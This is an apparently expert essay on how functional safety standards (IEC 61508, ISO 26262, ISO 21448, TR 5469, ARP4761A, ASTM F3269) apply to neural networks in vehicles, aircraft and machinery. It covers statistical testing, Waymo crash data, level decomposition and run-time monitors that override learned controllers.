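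Even a perfect test would not cover the rest of the function's equipment, its hardware fault tolerance or its systematic capability. Braband and Schäbe propose treating a trained model's errors statistically and giving them a share of the function's allowance for dangerous random failures. The test result could then be included in the PFD calculation with the figures for the valve and sensors, but the function would still have to meet the other requirements.

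The result would be most useful for a narrow protective task. If a trained model had to recognise signs of overpressure in the vessel, and engineers tested it on 10,000 independent, realistic examples, the bound would be good evidence about that part of the trip, but only for the version they tested.

### Updates restart the count

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests can support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Under this rule, a developer who retrains a model every month must restart testing every month. That may be manageable when the test is 10,000 automated tasks, but it severely limits evidence from the road. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would need 55 weeks without a death or a software change to reach 275 million miles.

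Discarding the old record seems wasteful if the new version is probably better. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving assessors would need in the earlier example, after the old version had covered 69 million miles without a death. If they were certain that the new version was no worse, they would need none. With 99% confidence they would need another 19 million miles, and with 80% confidence another 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessors no longer start with a direct 90% belief that the car is extremely safe, only a weaker belief that it is no worse than its predecessor.

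A more recent calculation also gives old evidence modest value. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving, with assessors 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving eventually added almost nothing. The calculation does not yet cover software changes, which are harder to judge because retraining can affect behaviour that developers did not intend to change.

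### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the estimate of 275 million miles in 2016. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would have needed about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. The simulated miles could support a claim about real roads only to the extent that the simulator reproduced those roads.

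Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using reports that US regulators require for its own crashes and police records for the human ones. The comparison covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. It includes crashes regardless of fault.

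| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or comparison vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The difference in serious crashes between Waymo and human drivers is too large to be luck. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 at the human rate. Given chance variation, Waymo's true average could plausibly be nearly nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure. Some serious crashes may be missing because Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, but dozens would have to be missing to erase the difference.

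An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The 68% reduction is large, though smaller than the reductions Waymo reports for injuries and airbag deployments.

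The data also show where the advantage is smaller. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. It had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13, a difference too small to rule out chance.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. Its mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million, over which human drivers would have had about three fatalities at the 2013 national rate. But RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies. With one death, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's fatality rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Over a billion miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 11 fatalities, so a fleet with two could show that it was safer. The national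 rate is only a rough comparison because it includes freeways and rural roads.

The record also covers a service that keeps changing. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because each release alone would have too few. The combined figures are strong evidence that the service has reduced injuries so far, but weaker evidence about next month's release, which Waymo assesses separately before it goes on the road. Remote staff advise the cars in unusual situations, so the record does not show how the cars would perform without them. It also includes little driving in snow, because none of the five cities gets much.

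Even this much driving is far too little to show that a system meets the strictest targets in functional safety. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 18 million hours. If one unchanged system had driven all of those hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be one failure in 6 million hours, which is in the SIL 2 band.

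## Why learned components do not fit the prescribed methods, and what has been proposed

Operating records cannot show that software meets the strictest targets, so developers of conventional software also rely on evidence about how people specified, built and checked it. A neural network includes conventional code, which mostly multiplies and adds numbers, but its behaviour comes from its weights, the values that training adjusts until the network's outputs match a set of examples.

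In a joint technical report, TR 5469, ISO and IEC examined how the prescribed methods apply to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards has republished the report as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An annex goes through the software tables of IEC 61508 row by row. Most of the methods still work for the code and libraries that run a neural network, but several are very difficult to apply to the trained model.

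### Conventional evidence applied to a neural network

Suppose a camera and a neural network must stop a warehouse forklift when a person is in its way. A conventional project would start with complete requirements, including a definition of a person, but nobody can write one that covers every posture, garment and half-hidden body. Developers instead use labelled images as the specification, and they can set rules for collecting and labelling them. In a road example from TR 5469, two people label every image independently and a third labels a random 10%. Such rules catch wrong labels, but they won't reveal that the images leave out some kinds of people.

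Tracing requirements to code fails for a related reason. If the forklift must stop for a crouching worker, developers can link that requirement to images of crouching workers and to the tests that use them. But they cannot identify the weights that implement it, as they could identify the lines that implement it in conventional code.

Structural coverage is easy to achieve and shows very little. Imagine a tiny detector that receives two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of an object and one for its height. It computes a score and stops the forklift if the score is above zero. Two training runs have produced different weights:

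- Network A: score = 4 × brightness + height − 3
- Network B: score = brightness + 4 × height − 3

| Scene | Brightness | Height | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in a bright vest | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5, stops | 1.5, stops |
| Empty floor | 0.1 | 0 | −2.6, drives on | −2.9, drives on |
| Worker in dark overalls | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.3, drives on | 0.8, stops |

The code has only one decision, with a single condition, so the first two scenes achieve full statement coverage, decision coverage and even MC/DC. Both networks pass both tests, yet a machine using network A would run over the worker in dark overalls. The two networks share the same code, so no measure of code coverage can distinguish them. A real network has far more weights but typically few or no branches, so a few images may be enough to run nearly all of its code.

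A design review would catch the mistake in this example, because a reviewer could see that network A gives brightness four times the weight of height. Under TR 5469, developers can treat a model as conventional software if people can analyse and verify what it has learned. When a network has millions of weights, reviewers can examine its layout and the choice of data, but they usually cannot work out what the weights will do.

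Changes to learned components are also harder to control. An engineer who corrects one conventional function can often limit retesting to the parts of the software that depend on it. If the forklift's developers retrain the network with added images of dark overalls, the weights that process every other image may change too, and the network may become worse at recognising crouching workers. The developers therefore need to repeat all their tests. Performance can also decline without any change to the network, for instance if the warehouse adopts new uniforms.

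*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the IET, a British engineering institution, concludes that developers will need alternative safety arguments to close the gap between AI and conventional good practice. It also notes that there are no generally agreed norms for good practice with AI.

### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

Braband and Schäbe report that the current edition of IEC 61508, in its table of techniques for software architecture, marks artificial intelligence for "fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The table gives the same rating to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault.

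Braband and Schäbe read this entry as concerning AI that repairs a control system while it is running, which would make the system unpredictable. Engineers sometimes read it more broadly, as a ban on neural networks. But a trained model that does the system's ordinary work is not reacting to a fault, so on Braband and Schäbe's reading the table does not forbid the forklift's detector. The detector's developers would still have to deal with all the other techniques in the standard.

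The European railway software standard has a broader entry that covers AI and machine learning in general. It makes no recommendation for software at the lowest grade, called basic integrity. iTeh's *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment that would acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical and give examples.

### Harm without a malfunction

On 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin (2024) recounts in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the car's sensors had detected her, but the system kept reclassifying her during the last five seconds. It braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. Uber had also disabled the braking system that Volvo had installed in the car.

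Harm of this kind can occur without a malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers it under the name "safety of the intended functionality". In slides on the standard, Simkin (2021) describes its subject as unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These can be gaps in the specification, such as not mentioning people who cross away from a marked crossing, or limits in performance, such as a camera that cannot pick out dark clothing at night.

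Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for the conditions that trigger such hazards. They then improve the design or restrict where and when the vehicle may drive, and test widely to find hazardous situations they had not thought of. The standard has no grades equivalent to ASIL A to D. Instead, the company sets a criterion for acceptable risk and decides how much testing would show that the vehicle meets it.

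Most of the dangerous errors made by the forklift's detector would be of this kind. A damaged memory chip could corrupt the weights, a type of fault that the methods in ISO 26262 address in cars. But if the training images included nobody in dark overalls, the detector would miss workers wearing them even while running exactly as built.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways. The usage level describes what the AI is for.

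| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without automated decisions, as in some diagnostic tools |
| B1 | A development tool only, for a function that can make automated decisions |
| B2 | A development tool only, with no automated decisions by the function |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often it must act |
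| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

The technology class describes how well existing methods fit the AI. In Class I, developers can use existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. In Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. One system may contain components of different classes. For example, the libraries that run a neural network can be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

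The two classifications combine as follows.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing principles plus additional requirements suited to the use | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
| D | Apply existing principles | Apply existing principles | Apply existing principles |

At levels A1 to C, the AI must finish learning before it enters service, and it may continue to learn while in use only at level D.

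The grid limits authority according to evidence, much like the reversed military matrix. A Class III model has no recognised place in a safety function, or anywhere else that it could affect one. But the grid leaves out severity, so the result is the same for a network that might bruise a worker and one that might kill a hundred people. Developers must still use a SIL or another level to decide how much evidence the additional requirements should produce. The wording for Class II is also the same at every level from A1 to C, although a network that decides when to stop a machine presumably needs more evidence than one that only affects how often a safety function must act.

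### A warehouse robot's protective stop

One example in TR 5469 is a warehouse robot that carries materials and must stop before it hits anyone. A neural network estimates the distance to whatever appears at each point in the robot's camera images. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close, and if so, stops the motor.

The network is at level A1 because it is part of a safety function and can make automated decisions. The rest of the chain can follow existing standards. This design also makes the network's task easier to specify, because engineers can measure the correct distance, whereas the category "person" has a vague boundary.

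The developers then list the properties the network needs and look for suitable methods for each. For example, they have to consider whether the network still works if the warehouse differs from the training images, and whether small changes in an image alter its output. To check the network's performance, they would define a correct output, measure errors in single pixels, whole images and sequences, and relate the results to existing standards for safety sensors. They would also decide in advance when to stop testing and have independent reviewers check the results. The example assigns the network to Class II because such methods are available.

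The example gives no SIL, permitted error rate or pass mark, so it shows how to plan the evidence but not how much would be enough. The assignment to Class II could also be too optimistic, because a developer could list a method for every property without showing that the methods reduce the risk enough.

Another annex, drawn mainly from earlier guidance, comes closer to a graded scheme. It lists measures for low, middle and high requirements, and each grade adds measures to those of the grade below.

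| Grade | Situations that the data must cover | Measures against unstable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Each major risk factor | Cross-validation, which tests the model on data held back from training |
| Middle | In principle, every pair of relevant risk factors | Training and testing with deliberately misleading inputs |
| High | Combinations chosen by engineering analysis, such as every set of three | Calculating how far an input can change before the output does |

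Suppose the robot's developers vary lighting, clothing, posture and distance, with three values for each. There are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones include every pair of values, such as dim light with dark clothing. If the network fails only when a worker in dark clothing crouches in dim light, those nine have a one-in-three chance of including that case. Including every set of three values takes at least 27 combinations. The annex does not match its grades to SILs, so the developers would have to justify their choice of grade.

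### AI that acts in a loop

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 describes AI systems too narrowly. In the text he quotes, a model holds knowledge, and a conventional algorithm queries it to produce an output such as a prediction. His counterexample is adaptive control. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted the control commands so that the pilot could fly normally even after the aircraft lost some control surfaces.

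Such a network issues commands that move the aircraft, which changes the sensor readings the network receives next. A wrong command can cause harm directly, and assessors cannot separate the network from a conventional algorithm that makes the decisions. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not fit adaptive controllers and that electrotechnical standards have not adequately addressed their safety.

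The published version of TR 5469 differs from the text that Ladkin quotes. It pairs a model with its parameters, which weakens his objection to the wording, but his main point still holds. A note in the published version acknowledges that its diagram of an AI system omits feedback loops for AI that is tightly bound into decisions or changes the real-world situation. The ban on learning in service at levels A1 to C would also exclude a controller that kept adapting in flight. Software agents raise a similar problem even when their weights are fixed, because each action changes the situation they must handle next.

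### The successor to TR 5469

TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, so an assessor cannot certify that a product complies with it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. The series will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI systems, and AI tools for developing safety functions. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, according to BSI, the British standards body.

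Committee voting on Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence*, a Serbian standards listing. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard*, a consultancy's notice for a webinar on 30 June 2026, still described the series as a draft that could change.

The next edition of IEC 61508 may depend on this work. A draft of its first part, published by BSI, applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II only in combination with TS 22440. It has no such route for Class III, although a SIL could still apply to the hardware that runs a Class III model. A BSI draft of the software part is less clear about Classes II and III. IEC registered the final draft of that part on 1 June 2026.

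In a forum post titled *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), the head of functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, reported that some people wanted light regulation for AI that makes only a small contribution to safety, with risk reduction below SIL 1. He favoured controls on requirements and versions, and solid proof that the concept works. He also suggested that engineers who must now defend using AI in a safety function might one day have to defend leaving it out, if it would have prevented an accident.

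### Road vehicles

Car makers already have their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), for use with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It covers both malfunctions and insufficient performance, from the first safety requirements to the evidence for an overall safety argument. In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the specification's technical content would be useful in other industries, because it does more than patch AI into a conventional approach.

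*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how the standards fit together, using the example of AI that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. Engineers first follow ISO 26262 to derive safety requirements for the car and divide them among its systems. ISO/PAS 8800 adds the step of allocating some requirements to the AI. If the AI cannot meet its share, the engineers must revisit the design of the surrounding system. ISO 21448 also applies to functions that use complex sensors, such as cameras.

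*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) starts with an ISO 21448 analysis and derives requirements for the AI from it. Its example is a module that detects whether an automated vehicle is inside the area where it is allowed to operate.

Both studies show how to derive requirements and organise an assessment, which is a much weaker result than certifying a trained network at ASIL B or D. When a company advertises certified AI, buyers need to check which part the certificate covers. For example, TR 5469 describes TensorRT as certified. TensorRT converts a trained network into a form that a machine can run, so its certificate is evidence about the conversion, not about whether the network recognises people.

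The automotive methods are also still in development. In June 2026, work began on two follow-up reports that DIN lists as new projects, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

### Whether AI needs its own SIL

Braband and Schäbe argued that AI needs a safety integrity level (SIL) if its errors could cause serious harm. Engineers can determine the level in the usual way, because the analysis treats a control system as a closed box. A missed pressure rise causes the same harm whether the box contains written rules or a trained model. Braband and Schäbe expect that nursing robots and self-driving cars will need a SIL, and that assistance systems normally won't if a person can always override them. The 737 MAX crashes show how important that ability to override is.

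The harder question is what would show that a trained model has met its level. Braband and Schäbe illustrate their idea of giving the model a share of the function's failure allowance with a SIL 1 example, in which the hardware receives half of the permitted failure probability of 0.1. They divide the other half as follows:

0.05 = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

The model may make a dangerous misclassification with a probability of 0.025, calculated from pessimistic estimates of the two values it learned from data. The remaining 0.025 covers the chance that even those estimates are too favourable.

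This allowance for uncertainty matters because underestimating how much a sensor's readings vary can roughly double the share of dangerous conditions a system misses. Suppose a sensor's readings in dangerous conditions are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and an estimated standard deviation of 1, and the system acts on any reading above 8. If the estimate is right, the system will miss 2.3% of dangerous conditions. If the true standard deviation is 1.2, it will miss 4.8%.

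Stricter levels allow the model very few dangerous errors. At SIL 4, an equal split would allow it 5 in 100,000 demands. Showing this by testing, at 95% confidence, would take about 60,000 independent, realistic demands without an error. Ladkin notes that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is controversial.

Others have looked for a measure specific to AI. Braband and Schäbe mention a proposal by Putzer for a number similar to a hazard rate, but found no concise definition of it. The draft of IEC 61508 instead uses technology classes to determine which additional requirements apply. A separate integrity scale for AI would have a serious disadvantage, because it would break the link between the required level and the harm that the whole function could do. Keeping the ordinary SIL preserves that link, but leaves assessors to decide what evidence can replace the methods that no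 longer work.

Braband and Schäbe proposed a small test of whether anyone can supply such evidence. A developer is given a set of points on a plane, each belonging to one of two groups, but not the rule that separates them. The developer may choose any classification method and, within limits, the number of points. The developer must then make a safety argument that satisfies a recognised standard, using only assumptions that someone could check in practice. Braband and Schäbe argue that if nobody can do this for points on a plane, at least some kinds of AI are unsuitable for safety-related work.

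Until there are methods that fit learned components, researchers have proposed two ways to avoid an extensive assessment of the model. Developers can use AI only where its errors would do no serious harm, or they can add a simpler conventional monitor that meets the required safety integrity level (SIL) and blocks the AI's dangerous decisions.

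## Dividing a function so that the learned part needs less assurance

Adding a conventional monitor can remove most of the assurance work for a learned component only if the standards allow one part of a function to meet the required level in place of another. The car and aircraft standards both allow this, provided no single fault or mistake can make both parts fail.

### Splitting an automotive level

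Part 9 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), gives the rules for cars. Engineers may replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, each sufficient to prevent the harm, and assign them to separate parts of the car. This is called ASIL decomposition, and the standard permits the following combinations.

| Required level | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D and QM, C and A, B and B |
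| ASIL C | C and QM, B and A |
| ASIL B | B and QM, A and A |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level, so two ASIL A parts cannot replace one ASIL C part.

In *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, Favaro and Piovesan (2011) describe a motor that must not start by mistake when the car is moving fast. The main processor reads several sensors and decides when to run the motor, so at first it needs ASIL D. The engineers then add a speed sensor and a small programmable circuit that disables the motor above a set speed. The circuit has its own clock and power supply, runs no software and costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. It takes on the ASIL D requirement, and the main processor's software drops to QM.

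A learned component could replace the main processor in this design, because the demanding assurance work now applies to a circuit that engineers can check thoroughly. The other combinations are less attractive. Two ASIL B parts would require two full processors with differently designed software, which Favaro and Piovesan consider prohibitively expensive, and the learned part would still have to meet ASIL B.

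Adding the circuit lowers a level only if the engineers also show that the two parts are independent, which is difficult if they share memory or an operating system. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that both parts keep the original ASIL if they are not independent enough. Even a valid split leaves the targets for random hardware failures at ASIL D, because decomposition mainly addresses systematic mistakes.

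### Splitting an aviation level

Aircraft designers can assign lower assurance levels when an accident requires several independent failures. They follow ARP4754B and its companion on safety assessment, ARP4761A, which has an appendix on assigning levels, according to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*. The functions or pieces of equipment that must all fail are called members. For the two most severe classes, designers have these options.

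| Failure condition | One member only | Several members, option 1 | Several members, option 2 | Minimum for the other members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A | Two at B | C |
| Hazardous | B | One at B | Two at C | D |

Each of the other members needs the level that matches the worst effect it could cause alone, or the minimum in the last column, whichever is higher.

Suppose an aircraft could fly into the ground only if two altitude systems gave false readings at the same time. Designers could develop one system to DAL A and the other to DAL C, or both to DAL B, if the systems were independent in two ways. First, they should work from different requirements, so that one wrong requirement cannot make both readings false. For instance, one could measure air pressure and the other could use satellite signals. Second, they should be developed separately, which should keep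 the same design or coding mistake out of both. If the two systems ran the same operating system, a fault in it could make both fail, so the operating system would need DAL A.

The minimum is a problem for learned components. A learned altitude system would need at least DAL C, whose objectives for requirements, code and tests fit trained models poorly. The automotive rules have no such minimum and allow a part at QM to be paired with one at ASIL D.

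### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose the pressure vessel has two shutoff channels, and each fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both, such as a deposit that blocks both sensors.

- Shared failures: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005
- Separate failures that coincide: (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0001
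- Both channels fail: about 0.0006, or 6 times in 10,000

The vessel's trip was allowed to fail at most 5 times in 10,000. The independent pair would easily meet that limit, but failures from shared causes alone are enough to reach it.

Shared causes of failure matter more when the channels are more reliable. If each channel failed once in 1,000 demands, an independent pair would fail once in a million. If 5% of each channel's failures were shared, the pair would fail about 51 times in a million.

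Two separately trained neural networks may share far more than 5% of their failures, because both may struggle with the same dark or cluttered images. If each network missed 1 person in 100 and half of the misses were shared, the pair would miss about 1 in 200, only half as many as one network alone. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that groups of diverse perception systems tend to be more reliable than their individual members. But they object that nobody can feasibly validate that the systems are independent enough to justify multiplying their failure rates, since shared failures may be too rare for testing to reveal.

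### A channel that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. It works when one channel is complex and the other is simple enough that it may contain no dangerous faults at all. The result is:

Probability that both fail ≤ probability that the complex channel fails × probability that the simple channel is imperfect

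Suppose a learned controller fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and assessors estimate a 1 in 100 chance that its monitor contains a dangerous fault. The two then fail together on at most 1 demand in 100,000. Testers could support the controller's failure rate by running it on about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure. The estimate for the monitor would come from analysis of its design, possibly including a mathematical proof.

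The multiplication is valid because whether the monitor has a fault doesn't depend on the next demand, so a difficult scene that may make the controller fail cannot introduce a fault into the monitor. The formula also covers the worst case, in which a faulty monitor fails every time the controller does.

Assessors can still be wrong about both channels for the same reason. If the engineers misunderstood the hazard, the controller's tests and the monitor's proof might both rest on that mistake. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for this possibility. In the example, a 1 in 10,000 chance that a misunderstanding makes both channels useless would raise the bound from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000.

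The argument also depends on the monitor staying simple. Nobody could plausibly claim that a large neural network is perfect, so a second network cannot serve as the monitor in the formula.

### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance means checking a system's behaviour while it operates and taking control away from it when necessary. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to 1998 work on control systems. The standards body ASTM first published a practice for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It applies to any "complex function" that developers have not built to accepted aviation standards, including machine learning. A typical cycle runs as follows.

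1. The learned component proposes an action, such as a new heading.
2. An input manager checks the data for the monitor. It rejects impossible values and compares measurements with one another.
3. The safety monitor compares the proposed action, or the aircraft's actual behaviour, with a trigger threshold.
4. If the behaviour is within the threshold, a switch passes on the learned component's command. Otherwise the monitor selects an assured fallback, which ASTM calls a recovery function, and the switch passes on its command instead.
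5. The monitor may return control to the learned component once its behaviour is acceptable again.

The threshold must lie well inside the true safety limit, because detection and recovery take time. One of the practice's examples is a German study of cargo drones that fly over unpopulated land. If a drone crosses a virtual boundary (geofence), the monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach a town. Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres per second, the monitor and switch need two seconds, and the drone can travel another 400 metres while descending. The geofence must then be at least 460 metres from the town, plus a margin for wind and measurement errors.

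Designers must also make sure that, at every point in the intended operation, the monitor can detect misbehaviour and the fallback can keep the aircraft safe. A working monitor does not help if the drone is too low for its parachute to open. ASTM requires designers to keep the system within the conditions where both work.

This arrangement moves the required level to simpler parts without reducing it. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the learned function would have needed DAL A, the monitor, switch and fallback all need DAL A. The developers can then update the learned function after certification with few changes to the approval. Monthly retraining would no longer invalidate the main safety evidence, as long as the new model stayed within the conditions the monitor and fallback were built for.

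ASTM's practice requires less assurance for the learned part than the aviation options for independent members, which set a minimum of DAL C for a catastrophic condition. But it does not give general permission to fly unassured software. ASTM acknowledged that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions, and it tells designers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed complex function.

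### Flight tests

The best-established example in ASTM's practice protects against human error. US Air Force F-16s carry an automatic system that predicts collisions with the ground. When impact is imminent, the system takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control once the aircraft is clear. ASTM classes the pilot as the "unassured function" because even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness.

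Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a less abrupt method on a modified F-16. Their software repeatedly calculates whether a backup manoeuvre could still return the aircraft to safe flight. It passes on the pilot's commands unchanged when the aircraft is far from a limit, blends them with the backup manoeuvre near a limit, and lets the backup take over completely at the limit. A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and sometimes tried to break the limits. The software kept the aircraft within its limits on acceleration, altitude and position every time.

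If the 14 tests were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 5, at 95% confidence. The mathematical proof behind the method is stronger evidence, and it holds if the model of the aircraft is accurate. The software supervised a person in these flights, so the tests do not show how often a learned controller would trigger it. Learned agents had flown dogfights in earlier tests on the same aircraft, but with safety pilots aboard who could disengage them. The pilots never had to, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

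Collins Aerospace and Boeing demonstrated the arrangement with a neural network. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a test aircraft that had to avoid a second aircraft. The network and a conventional backup planner each produced an avoidance plan. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, checked whether the plans would keep them far enough apart, and chose which plan to execute. The team also tested a deliberately defective network.

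Mathematical analysis of the Boeing network showed why it needed supervision. The network always turned away, as intended, when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but it did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor that predicts the distance between the aircraft can reject a plan that would bring them too close, even if no one can explain why the network produced it.

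### Little trust in the AI, much in its guards

Bloomfield and Rushby base a general policy on this arrangement. They doubt that anyone can understand a learned component well enough for high assurance, so they would trust AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards". Engineers can build and assure the simplest of these by conventional methods. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this policy with attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy through training, testing and internal safeguards. They welcome that work but do not think it can justify a claim that dangerous failures will stay below a stated rate.

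The proposal depends on a distinction between perception and action. A perception system models the surroundings, such as the positions of nearby cars, and an action system uses that model to decide what to do. Conventional software can often check the action, since the laws of motion determine whether a car can stop in time, but the check is only as accurate as the model of the surroundings.

A geofence works well because ordinary navigation equipment can give the guard the aircraft's position. Designers can sometimes change a task to make such a guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on a separate track, where it would not need sophisticated AI to perceive other traffic.

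### When no simple check exists

If a car's perception system fails to detect a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same model of the surroundings will approve a path through the pedestrian, even if the guard's own software is perfect.

The model can also be wrong after the sensors have detected someone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the system in the Uber crash in Tempe reclassified the woman who was killed so often that it never established a predicted path for her. A guard that relied on that path would have had nothing to check.

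Giving the guard its own learned perception system would help, but the two systems might still miss the same people. A guard could instead react to any obstacle without recognising it. On the warehouse forklift, a laser scanner could trigger the brakes whenever anything came within a set distance, whether it was a worker in dark overalls or a pallet.

This is harder on public roads, where cars constantly pass close to other objects. Radar with emergency braking can prevent some forward collisions, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which automatic emergency braking did not help against side collisions at intersections. Even if these many kinds of accident call for only a few last-second responses, mainly braking and swerving, a simple guard would still have to choose the right one every time.

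A guard could be simpler if it had to work only in narrow conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several guards, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways. Another component would have to identify the conditions and select the guard. The National Academies committee warns that a detector of operating conditions will make errors if it relies on learned perception, and that methods for detecting unfamiliar objects are never perfect.

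### False alarms and unsafe fallbacks

A guard that checks a forklift ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raised a false alarm on one check in a million, it would still stop the forklift about once every 28 hours. A fleet of 100 forklifts, each working 16 hours a day, would have nearly 60 false stops daily, and staff might switch the guards off.

*Aero-VPA* (2026) reports how a safety shield both helped and hindered one learned model on a drone-flying benchmark.

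| Result | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crashes | 130 missions | 40 missions |
| Missions that ran out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

The shield prevented many crashes, though some of the missions it saved from crashing timed out instead. In 98 missions the drone crashed only without the shield, compared with eight in which it crashed only with it. There were still 40 crashes with the shield, so it was far from an assured guard. Part of its fallback was itself learned.

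Bloomfield and Rushby would reduce unnecessary interventions by placing a second AI system between the main one and the simple guard. Suppose the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The guard would detect an unidentified obstacle and brake hard. The middle system, which also treats the object as an obstacle, could change lanes earlier. The middle system would not need high assurance, because it is meant to make emergency braking rarer and the simple guard would still provide the protection.

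The fallback can also cause harm. Emergency braking may prevent a collision in front and cause one behind, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the victim for several yards. Pulling over is normally sensible after a collision, but the taxi had not recognised that someone was underneath it. Analysts therefore need to assess the fallback in the situations that trigger it, including when the sensors are wrong.

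### The authority a monitor can support

A learned component may act freely within the limits that its monitor and fallback can enforce. The cargo drone could choose any route, speed and altitude over the unpopulated land, and nobody would need to explain its choices to show that it will avoid the town. If it also had to land in a street, the geofence would be no evidence that the street was clear. The developers would need another guard to check for people, or strong evidence about the learned component itself.

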